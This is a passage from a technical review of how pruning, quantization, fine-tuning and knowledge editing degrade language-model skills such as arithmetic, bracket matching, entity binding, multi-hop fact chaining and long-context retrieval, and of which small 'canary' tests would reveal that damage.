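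One pruned model worked out a word problem about chickens correctly until it had to multiply 32 by 6. It wrote 364 instead of 192, then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448 instead of 2,548. Such slips became more common after pruning, but they are not the main reason for the lower GSM8K scores. The researchers had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort 100 wrong answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the pruned and fine-tuned version. Answers with only calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while those with only reasoning errors stayed level at 67 and 66. The samples were the same size, but wrong answers had become much more common overall. Per 1,000 questions, they rose from about 106 to 706, reasoning errors from about 70 to 470, and answers with a calculation error from about 16 to 200.

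Calculation errors thus grew fastest, but about two thirds of the additional failures were pure reasoning errors. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that bare sums can serve as a canary for damage that extends beyond arithmetic.

Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Even after this training, Minitron scored 13% on the first-digit test, compared with 58% for the original. After the team fine-tuned it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. This case is only suggestive, because Minitron differs from the team's own models in the number of layers removed, how they were chosen and the training data. Minitron's makers also reported better results after later training stages, including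 fine-tuning on mathematics and code, which the public version lacks.

### Brackets

Code must close every opening bracket with one of the same type, in reverse order. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen, unbalanced brackets in the code it wrote increased sharply. In one typical error, a pruned model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one. Removing layers from Mistral also caused other faults, such as badly formed markers around blocks of code.

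Errors in finished programs could have many causes, so the team tested bracket matching directly with 200 Python expressions, each missing only its final bracket. Qwen supplied the correct bracket 85% of the time. Removing a quarter of its layers reduced its accuracy to 40%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing if the three bracket types were equally common. Fine-tuning the pruned model raised its accuracy to 49.5%.

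Training restored bracket matching less than arithmetic. Qwen regained 37 of the 59 points it had lost on the first-digit test, but only 9.5 of the 45 it had lost on brackets, and with 200 items, chance could account for much of the bracket gain. If the difference is real, a bracket test would still reveal missing layers after arithmetic scores had partly recovered. However, the direct test covers only one model.

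### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization keeps every layer but makes the weights in all of them slightly inaccurate. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 quantized configurations of ten open models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits per weight. The methods were plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ (which rescales the most important weights before rounding) and SpQR (which keeps a few sensitive weights at higher precision).

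The researchers sorted eleven tests into three groups. HellaSwag, PIQA and three similar tests measure common sense. MMLU and TriviaQA measure knowledge. The reasoning group contains GSM8K and three multiple-choice tests: MathQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge. Before calculating retention, the team subtracted the score that guessing would give:

retention = 100 × (quantized score − guessing) / (original score − guessing)

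At 4 bits, models with 7 to 14 billion weights kept between 87% and 99% of their overall performance, and performance held up well in all three task groups (common sense, knowledge and reasoning). At 2 bits, which the team tested only with GPTQ, performance fell severely in every group and nearly collapsed in knowledge and reasoning. The groups differed most clearly at 3 bits. Across the 25 combinations of model and method in the main comparison, models kept an average of 87% of their performance in common sense, 74% in knowledge and 70% in reasoning.

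On average, knowledge fell nearly as far as reasoning, and it fell further in 10 of the 25 combinations, which suggests that reasoning is not always the first ability to suffer. For example, Llama-3-8B with GPTQ kept 58% of its knowledge score and 60% of its reasoning score. In contrast, Llama-2-13B with AWQ kept 87% of its knowledge score and 72% of its reasoning score.

Size changed the order as well. The table gives retention for five Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ, on nine of the tests.

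| Retention (%) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, overall | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 bits, common sense | 55.3 | 70.2 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| 3 bits, knowledge | 15.5 | 39.0 | 66.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
| 3 bits, reasoning | 20.9 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| 2 bits, overall | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Reasoning scores fell much more than knowledge scores in the model with 1.7 billion weights, but slightly less in the smallest and largest models. The quantization method mattered even more than the type of task. Going from 4 to 3 bits lowered scores by a median of 43.7 points with plain rounding and 5.9 with SpQR.

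The knowledge and reasoning groups differ in more than the skill they test. One of the two knowledge tests requires a written answer, but only one of the four reasoning tests does, so answer format may have lowered the knowledge figures. Some questions in the reasoning group also involve no calculation. The results therefore leave open whether bare sums are more fragile than facts. At 3 bits, though, a short test of facts might have given as clear a warning as a reasoning test did. In von Rad and colleagues' 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, mathematics scores fell and MMLU scores did not.

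### Why the same rounding affects tasks differently

Zhou and colleagues explain differences between tasks by comparing the signal in a model with the noise that quantization adds. Let w be the weights that produce one output of a matrix, δ their rounding errors and x an incoming vector. The original output is wᵀx, and the error is δᵀx. The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is

SNR = 10 log₁₀( E[(wᵀx)²] / E[(δᵀx)²] )

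where E is the average over the tokens of a text. At 10 decibels, the signal has ten times the energy of the error. The ratio splits exactly into three terms, SNR = M + S − N:

M = 10 log₁₀( ‖w‖² / ‖δ‖² )

S = 10 log₁₀( E[(wᵀx)²] / (‖w‖² E[‖x‖²]) )

N = 10 log₁₀( E[(δᵀx)²] / (‖δ‖² E[‖x‖²]) )

M compares the size of the weights with the size of their errors and is the same for every task. S measures how well the incoming vectors line up with the weights, and N measures how well they line up with the errors. The same damaged weights can therefore affect two tasks very differently. For example, if rounding shifts the first of two weights by 0.1 and leaves the second exact, the vector (5, 0) produces an error of 0.5, while (0, 5) produces no error.

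The team measured these terms at 3 bits for ordinary text, HellaSwag and GSM8K. GSM8K had the lowest ratio, mainly because its N was larger. GSM8K's vectors point more in the directions where the rounding errors lie.

The ratio tracks performance well within a single task. Among pairs of models that differed only in their number of bits, the one with the higher ratio also had the higher retention 98% of the time. For pairs that differed only in method, this held 87 to 89% of the time. But no pair compared different tasks, and the three texts include no test of knowledge. The analysis suggests why scores fall more on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but not why they fall so far on knowledge tests.

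A second calculation follows the error through the layers. If R is the error energy relative to the signal, then approximately

R(l+1) = G(l) · R(l) + Q(l)

where Q(l) is the new error that layer l adds and G(l) is the factor by which the layer multiplies the error it receives. If each of 30 layers adds 0.01 and passes on earlier errors unchanged, the total is 0.30. If each also amplifies them by 10%, it is 1.64. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the middle layers amplified errors persistently, whereas those in the larger models mostly passed them on unchanged or weakened them slightly. The larger models also added less error per layer. An alarm threshold set on a small model may therefore not suit a large one.

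### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so rounding errors might accumulate. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested seven of these models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on mathematics, science and programming. With the better method for each model, storing weights in 4 bits lowered the average score by 1.4 points in the smallest model and 0.8 points in one with 32 billion weights. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost more than 10 points and the 32-billion-weight model lost about 3.

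Accuracy fell more on harder problems. When Liu and colleagues also stored activations in 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight model lost 4.2 points on AIME (a set of 120 competition problems), 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. The loss on AIME amounts to five problems, which could be chance. The training method may matter too. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME at 3 bits, compared with 10 for a model of the same size trained on a stronger model's solutions.

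Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found a similar effect of difficulty. The table shows accuracy before and after 3-bit quantization with AWQ. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 84.2 → 63.5 | 85.6 → 47.0 | 24.4 → 4.4 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Qwen, 14B | 94.1 → 93.0 | 94.6 → 93.0 | 57.8 → 48.9 | 49.6 → 42.2 |
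| QwQ-32B | 95.7 → 95.9 | 97.2 → 96.0 | 76.7 → 60.0 | 62.3 → 51.5 |

QwQ-32B's GSM8K scores showed no sign of damage, even though its accuracy fell by almost 17 points on AIME and 11 on LiveCodeBench. A canary has to be hard enough that the model being tested makes some close decisions.

Even in mathematics, some of the losses came from a model failing to settle on a right answer it had already found. On MATH-500, the smallest model's errors rose from 72 to 265 out of 500. It had reached the right answer in its working in 139 of the 265, up from 19. It then rechecked its result, tried other approaches and sometimes never finished. Its working grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400 on average. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors, after checking that it agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time.

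They also measured KL divergence for each kind of token. It was lowest for digits and mathematical symbols, and among the highest for words such as "Wait" and "But", which tend to occur where the original model is uncertain about what comes next. When the researchers lowered the logits of 50 such words by a fixed amount, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. They chose the best of eight amounts using the same test, which somewhat inflates the gain. Still, the intervention didn't change the weights, so it can't have repaired the model's arithmetic. The stability of digits is weaker evidence that arithmetic was intact, because many digits in a written solution are copied from earlier ones.

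The same problem is much worse at 2 bits. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-8B solved only 17.2% of MATH-500, often because it repeated itself until it reached its output limit. Some loops began before the model reached an answer and others began after. A program that detects loops and either takes an earlier answer or hands the problem to the 16-bit original raised the score to 74.2%, though part of that gain came from the original model.

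The larger Qwen3-32B stayed close to its original accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, even at 2 bits. It lost accuracy on PIQA and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense, although it usually finished its reasoning normally. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite order at 3 bits, with mathematics failing before common sense. Their models collapsed almost completely at 2 bits, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to the damage. Their largest Qwen3 model had 14 billion weights, and the tests differed too.

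### How sensitive each skill is

Arithmetic is highly sensitive to the removal of layers. The damage shows clearly even on bare sums, which require no written working, and it still shows after fine-tuning has restored most multiple-choice scores. The effect of quantization depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems. Models with at least 7 billion weights usually lose little at 4 bits. At 3 bits, small models get worse at easy word problems, while large models get worse mainly at hard problems. It is uncertain how much quantization damages calculation itself, because Shrestha and colleagues gave their bare sums only to models with missing layers, and the quantization results come from word problems and broader tests. None of these experiments covers knowledge editing or safety tuning.

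Bracket matching also declines sharply when layers are removed and seems harder to restore than arithmetic, although the controlled evidence comes from one model. The quantization studies did not test bracket matching separately. Their programming scores fell at 3 bits, but a program can fail for many reasons other than an unmatched bracket.

None of these studies tested counting before and after a weight change, so they provide no direct evidence about it. Bracket matching is the nearest substitute. With a single type of bracket, a reader can check the balance by adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. But a model asked for one missing bracket could instead look for the unmatched opening bracket, so a low score doesn't prove that it has lost the ability to count. A direct test would give the original and altered models the same rows of items at a range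 of lengths. It would also need to keep the symbols and separators fixed, because Dai and Fan found that the separator alone can change how far a model counts.

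## Binding and multi-hop reasoning

Binding connects pieces of information in a model's input, while multi-hop reasoning about general knowledge connects facts stored in the model's weights. A knowledge edit can change a stored fact directly, but it can harm binding only by disrupting the parts of the model that track information in the input.

### How a model keeps pairs apart

Take a text with three people, three boxes and one swap:

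> Ana has the red box, Ben has the blue box and Carla has the green box. Ana and Carla swap boxes. Who has the red box?

The answer is Carla. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, called a binding ID. Ana and red get label 1, Ben and blue get label 2, and Carla and green get label 3. When asked what Ben has, the model retrieves the colour with Ben's label.

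In this account, each label is a vector that the model adds to its representation of a word. For pair number k:

name vector = f(name) + b(k)

colour vector = g(colour) + c(k)

If this is right, changing only the labels should change which country the model matches with each person. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights, using short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries. The model's accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, as expected if it placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the labels of the people, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97–99%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. The same mechanism appeared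 in every sufficiently large model of two families, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how a smaller model, Llama-7B, looks up the answer. Their texts placed seven objects in seven boxes and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". A circuit of 72 attention heads, in four groups, accounted for the model's whole accuracy:

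1. At the first mention of Box F, heads collect information about that clause.
2. At the second mention, in the question, other heads pick this information up.
3. A third group carries it to the last token.
4. The final group uses it to find the object, such as "apple", and raises that word's logit.

The heads mainly pass along the clause's position in the list, not the name of the box or the object. For a question about Ben, they would pass along something like "second pair". Position here means the pair's number in the list, so the result is compatible with another of Feng and Steinhardt's findings, that shifting the encoded positions of the words hardly changed the answers.

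Positional lookup works less well in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. With 20 groups of items, position determined a small Gemma model's answers at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle, where many wrong answers came from neighbouring groups. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds the clause containing the word in the question, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer word. A mathematical model combining all three mechanisms reproduced the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

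This suggests that a binding canary would be more sensitive with a question about the tenth of 20 pairs than with one about three people. With only three people, several mechanisms can each supply the right answer, so damage to one may not show.

### What happens at the swap

A model could update its pairs while reading, so that Ana is paired with green as soon as the swap sentence ends, or it could keep the original pairs and work out the answer when the question comes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second method in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. Their texts described seven boxes and then objects being added, removed or moved.

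The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal vectors. Just before CodeLlama-13B gave its answer, probes could correctly locate any given object from the text less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Other probes, which only classified whether an object was in the box the question asked about, were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model thus gathers information about one box when it needs it, rather than keeping track of what is in all seven. It also doesn't work through the changes in order from layer to layer.

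This shortcut causes errors because when a text removes an object, the model marks the object as removed without properly registering which box it came from. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should still be in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out of its answer 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49% of the time. When a text removed an object and then put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B lost track of it in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 1%. Erasing CodeLlama-13B's "removed" mark brought back the hat in 66% of the failed cases, which confirms that the mark was a main cause.

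An unaltered model can therefore fail a binding test because of a weakness it always had, so engineers need its score as a baseline. The swap in the example may also be harder than these operations. "Ana and Carla swap boxes" doesn't mention any colour, whereas Tang and colleagues' texts name each object that moves. Tang and colleagues suspect that this naming lets models avoid updating step by step, so their results may not apply to the swap.

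### Binding after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on 500 box problems without any changes to the contents. Guessing would score 14%.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (added weights) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

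Training on conversations preserved the skill, and training on arithmetic improved it by 16 points, although the arithmetic problems contained no boxes. The original 72 heads still accounted for most of the performance in all versions. When the researchers traced the circuits of the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Copying internal vectors from these models into Llama-7B improved its answers, mainly because the vectors carried better information about position. A binding score can therefore rise after a weight change, and the rise gives little information about whether other skills have suffered.

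*PragWorld* (2025) tested entity tracking in conversations with 364 yes-or-no questions and also found that fine-tuning improved every model, especially small ones with 0.5 or 1 billion weights.

The clearest sign of harm comes from *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), which compared OLMo 2 models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Accuracy on explicit questions rose by up to 52.4 points. On an implicit test of the same ability, accuracy did not improve, and the model with 1 billion weights fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The paper concludes that instruction tuning helped models express what they track in a question-and-answer format without improving the tracking itself. A canary made only of explicit questions would have shown a gain and missed the loss.

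### Two facts in one pass

A prompt can also require a model to combine facts that are not in the text. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model needs to recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song (the first hop) and that his mother was Lula (the second hop). Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated link between the two facts.

If the model has to answer immediately, it must complete both hops in a single forward pass, which runs each layer once in a fixed order. The early layers have to identify Stevie Wonder so that later layers can look up his mother. If the model identifies him too late, it may know both facts and still fail to combine them.

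*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) looked for signs of this process with TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 questions of 52 types. It found substantial evidence that models complete the first hop internally. Evidence for the whole chain varied widely by question type. It was strong for up to 23% of the types, with signs of both hops in more than 80% of cases. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) examined neurons linked to particular facts and found that two-hop questions activate the stored facts less than direct questions do.

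Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured how early the bridge has to be available in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The prompts described the bridge, as in "the country of citizenship of" a person, and asked for a fact about it. Shi replaced the vector at the end of the description with the one the model produces when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence. Doing this in layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, while doing it in late layers hardly helped. Accuracy was 34% when the prompt named the country.

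Writing out the reasoning removes this time limit. Once the model has written "The singer is Stevie Wonder", the name is part of its input, so the next forward pass can use it from the first layer. The 2024 study of knowledge neurons found that step-by-step reasoning also strengthens recall of the individual facts, though not equally in all models.

Written reasoning carries a different risk, because each step depends on the ones before. *The Quantization Trap* (2026) argues that small errors from quantization therefore compound. The formula rⁿ relies on the same reasoning and has the same weaknesses. The paper counts steps of arithmetic and single tokens as "hops", so its argument isn't specific to chaining facts. A canary question that requires an immediate answer tests chaining inside the model, while one that allows working also tests whether the model can keep a written argument sound.

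### A failed update and a damaged skill

After a knowledge edit, a model can get a multi-hop question wrong for several reasons. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that the Space Needle stands in Paris instead of Seattle, then asks five questions:

| Question | Right answer after the edit | What a new error indicates |
|---|---|---|
| In which city is the Space Needle? | Paris | The edit did not work |
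| Which river flows through the city where the Space Needle stands? | The Seine | The edit did not carry over |
| Which country has Oslo as its capital? | Norway | The model lost a fact |
| What is the currency of Norway? | The krone | The model lost a fact |
| What is the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo? | The krone | If both Norway answers are right: the model lost some of its ability to chain facts |

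An error on the Seine question is a failed update, because the model made only part of the change the engineer asked for and nothing that worked before has stopped working. An error on the last question, after right answers to the two before it, points to a damaged skill, because the edit had nothing to do with Norway and the model could combine these facts before. Only this failure to chain unedited facts is the hidden damage that a multi-hop canary should detect. Losing the facts themselves is also damage, but simple questions reveal it.

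Most research on multi-hop questions after editing concerns failed updates. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a widely used test whose questions depend on edited facts. After real-world updates, GPT-J recalled the new facts almost perfectly with every editing method except fine-tuning, but its performance on multi-hop questions fell well below that of the unedited model. Letting the model write out its reasoning helped considerably. Editing up to 3,000 groups of facts at once reduced multi-hop performance further. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model edited with AlphaEdit recalled 96.5% of its new facts but answered only 4.3% of the questions that built on them.

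Researchers call an edit's consequences for related facts ripple effects. For example, if a country gets a new president, it usually also gets a new first lady. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen et al., 2025) used the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether models draw such conclusions. MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B succeeded 99.8% of the time, but the model gave the right logical consequence only 18.6% of the time.

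Some of these errors may come from the test. If an edit changes which university a person attended, the benchmark may include a question about where that person lived, with the university's real location as the correct answer. A model that had the university in the wrong city before the edit will fail, even if it uses the edit correctly. Dong and colleagues therefore made versions of the benchmark that either rely only on facts the model already has or supply the missing fact in the prompt.

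Ripples can also reach facts that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the model also lost 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. These losses are damage, but they concern single facts close to the edit, so they don't show whether the model can still chain the facts it has kept.

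### Why edits do not carry over

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested the effect of timing by applying ROME to different layers of GPT-J. They edited the first fact of 240 two-hop questions and the second fact of 359 others. The model had to answer without writing out any steps. The table shows its accuracy both on direct questions about the new fact, worded differently from the edit, and on two-hop questions that required that fact.

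| Edited layer | New first fact, asked directly | Two-hop question | New second fact, asked directly | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

A new first fact works best when edited into an early layer, where later layers can still build on it. A new second fact works better in a late layer, because the model has to identify the bridge before it can use the fact. Edits in late layers also often fail when the question uses different words, which explains some of the pattern. But the pattern remains when two-hop accuracy is divided by accuracy on direct questions. For first facts, this ratio falls from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20. For second facts, it rises from 5% to 36%.

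*CaKE* (2025) explains why models have such difficulty using an edited second fact in a two-hop question. ROME ties a new fact to the vector for its subject at the edited layer. The subject of the second fact is the bridge, which does not appear in the question. If the model identifies the bridge only after the edited layer, the edit has no effect and the model uses the old fact. Shi found the same weakness in AlphaEdit, which also edits early layers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 58% of questions correctly when only the first fact was new and 9% when only the second was.

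He and colleagues also found that an edited fact can be too strong. After an edit to layer 5, GPT-J answered 85 two-hop questions correctly. When they excluded the new first-hop answer from its possible outputs, the number rose to 121. The model had often given the first-hop answer instead of the final one. In the unedited model, the same exclusion raised the number only from 121 to 125.

As a remedy, they stored copies of each new fact in six layers, which raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the copies also made the model's text much more repetitive and lowered its score from 76.3% to 17.0% on a separate test of whether similar subjects kept their original facts.

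Fine-tuning has a related problem, which researchers call the two-hop curse. In Shi's experiments, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights recalled facts learned by fine-tuning with 97–100% accuracy. But each model scored 30% on 213 questions that used a new fact as the first hop and an old fact as the second. The models scored 51–54% when the same chains used their original facts. After learning that a skater was now a citizen of Latvia, one model completed "The official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship is" with "Latvia".

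Shi traced this to the second hop's input. In the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's vector for "the country where she holds citizenship" should resemble its vector for "Latvia". On Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second hop finishes reading the bridge, the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before training and only 38% afterwards. Fine-tuning had taught the model which word to output but had hardly changed the information that later layers could use.

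To test this explanation, Shi inserted the vector for the new entity at the bridge and changed nothing else. On a fill-in version of the questions, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. Shi therefore concludes that the second hop still works and that the failure comes only from the update.

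The figures support most of that conclusion. However, the same insertion in the unedited Qwen2.5-7B gave 68%, which leaves a gap of 13 to 14 points. The gaps for the other two models are 7 to 22 points. Fine-tuning may have somewhat harmed the second hop or the facts it needs. In the same experiments, plain fine-tuning on a single fact left Qwen2.5-7B with only 42% of the similar facts it had known and 83% of the unrelated ones.

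Shi's remedy adds a term to the training objective:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's vector for the description of the bridge, and e is the original model's vector for the new entity when given its name. Training makes h more like e, while another term keeps the vectors for similar subjects where they were. With both terms, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 213 questions rose from 30% to 71%, and the model kept 66% of similar facts and 92% of unrelated ones. Changing how the fact is stored raised accuracy without any training on multi-hop questions, which is further evidence that the low scores mostly reflect a failed update.

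### Chains that no one edited

There is little direct evidence on whether models get worse at chaining facts that the change did not target. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test, using TwoHopFact questions to compare models before and after quantization. Quantization does not target any fact, so every question tests untargeted knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two single facts and for the question that combines them.

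| Model | Version | First fact | Second fact | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 25.0 | 39.1 | 20.6 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 22.3 | 37.4 | 19.6 |
| | AWQ | 22.1 | 38.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 35.2 | 40.5 | 24.7 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 32.2 | 45.2 | 23.3 |
| | AWQ | 24.7 | 35.6 | 21.8 |

Two-hop accuracy fell by one to three points, which in relative terms was about the same as the drop in first-fact accuracy, or smaller. With AWQ, for example, the larger model lost 30% of its first-fact score but only 12% of its two-hop score. These averages show no damage to chaining beyond the loss of single facts. Another 4-bit method, bitsandbytes, left both models' scores almost unchanged.

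A two-hop canary would also have missed a much larger loss. After 4-bit GPTQ quantization, the 14-billion-weight model's score on a separate set of 9,696 single-fact questions fell from 73.1% to 25.2%, while its two-hop score fell by 1.4 points. Its score on the single facts in TwoHopFact also barely fell, so the larger drop may have depended on the kind of question or its wording.

The results for a third model, Llama3-8B, are hard to interpret. The original answered 4.5% of the two-hop questions correctly, and an 8-bit version answered 20.9%. Rounding the weights is unlikely to add so much knowledge, so the two versions may have responded differently to the form of the prompts.

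A fairer measure of chaining would consider only questions for which the model knows both facts:

chaining rate = right two-hop answers / questions with both single facts right

Suppose a model knows both facts for 800 two-hop questions and answers 400 of those questions correctly. After a weight change, it knows both facts for 600 and answers 300 correctly. Its two-hop score has fallen by a quarter because it has lost facts, but its chaining rate is still 50%. If it still knew both facts for 800 questions and answered only 300 correctly, the chaining rate would have dropped to 37.5%, which would indicate damage to its ability to combine facts.

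Shi comes closer to this measure with a test that adds no new information. Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on true facts, then asked questions that required combining each one, as the first hop, with a second fact that was not in the training data. On the 203 questions whose two facts the original model already knew, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 75% to 57%.

Even so, each chain included a fact that the training had touched, so the result doesn't show that the model became worse at chaining in general. Some of the loss may also come from forgetting the second fact in a chain, since the model's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 75% to 69%. Some right answers also need no chaining. When Shi changed the first entity so that it led to a different bridge, the original model still gave the old answer to 7.9% of the questions, probably because it associated that answer with the wording.

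*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests whether a model trained on an artificial world of facts can still combine them after an edit, and scores edited and retained facts separately. The ability declined for both. This is evidence that editing can damage the ability to chain facts, but a model trained on a small invented world may be more sensitive to edits than one trained on ordinary text.

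The two failures are easier to separate for binding because the pairs exist only in the prompt, so no edit can have changed them. A test can also use new names and objects each time. However, these studies compared binding scores only before and after fine-tuning, not before and after quantization, pruning or knowledge editing, where a drop in the score would be direct evidence of a damaged skill.

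## Long-context retrieval

In a retrieval test, as in a binding test, the model must answer using information that appears only in the prompt. The retrieval prompt is longer, so the model must find one fact among tens of thousands of tokens and copy it exactly.

Most retrieval tests hide a short sentence (the needle) at a random point in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). RULER, a widely used program, generates such tests at any length. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes a simple version in which the needle gives the "special magic number" for some key word, and the haystack repeats sentences such as "The grass is green." A program checks whether the number appears in the model's answer. Harder versions add other key words with their own numbers as distractors, or require the model to give several numbers at once.

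*Predicting Future Utility* (2026) outlines three other kinds of task in RULER. In variable tracking, the model follows a chain of assignments, such as X = 5 and later Y = X. In aggregation, it picks out words by how often they occur. In question answering, it answers questions using ordinary passages mixed with irrelevant ones.

### How a model finds the needle

Suppose a text of 60,000 tokens contains the sentence "The magic number for harbour is 7405", and the prompt ends with "The magic number for harbour is". An attention head can find the number in four steps:

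1. For every token in the text, the head computes a key, which determines what the token matches, and a value, which holds the information it can pass on. These are not the keys and values of knowledge editing.
2. At the last token, the head computes a query and compares it with every key. A closer match gives a higher score s.
3. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the same formula that turns logits into probabilities.
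4. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. If "7405" has most of the weight, the sum mainly carries information about that number and raises its logit.

The match is possible because earlier layers have passed information about "harbour" to the tokens that follow it. If the number spans several tokens, the model repeats the search for each one, and a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

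### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that only 3 to 6% of a model's attention heads were "retrieval heads", which they defined as heads with an average retrieval score above 0.1. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that a head copies. A token counts as copied if the head gives it more weight than any other token and the model then writes it. They ran about 600 tests per model, on texts of up to 50,000 tokens.

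Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's needle-in-a-haystack score to below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less harm. Retrieval failed in stages. In one test, the needle, a sentence hidden in a long text, said that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads off, a model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park, and with all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

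Switching off retrieval heads barely changed MMLU scores when the model answered without written reasoning, presumably because it relied on knowledge stored in its feed-forward networks. The model did considerably worse when it wrote out its reasoning, because it could no longer look back reliably at the question. MMLU is commonly run without written reasoning, so a model can lose most of its retrieval ability with little change in its score.

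An attention head can retrieve information without copying the token it attends to. If a text says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower and the question asks who lives in France, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". Wu and colleagues' score misses such a head because the model writes a different token from the one the head attends to. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) therefore measures how much each head raises the right answer's logit using information from the needle, compared with information from the rest of the text.

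NoLiMa is a needle test in which the question and needle share no wording. Neutralising the top 50 non-literal heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its NoLiMa score, which measures overlap with the right answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Neutralising 50 heads chosen for copying lowered it only to 0.292. Without the non-literal heads, accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions about supplied texts, also fell from 55% to 8%. The model still answered simple sums and questions about well-known facts as well as before, so an arithmetic canary would have missed the damage.

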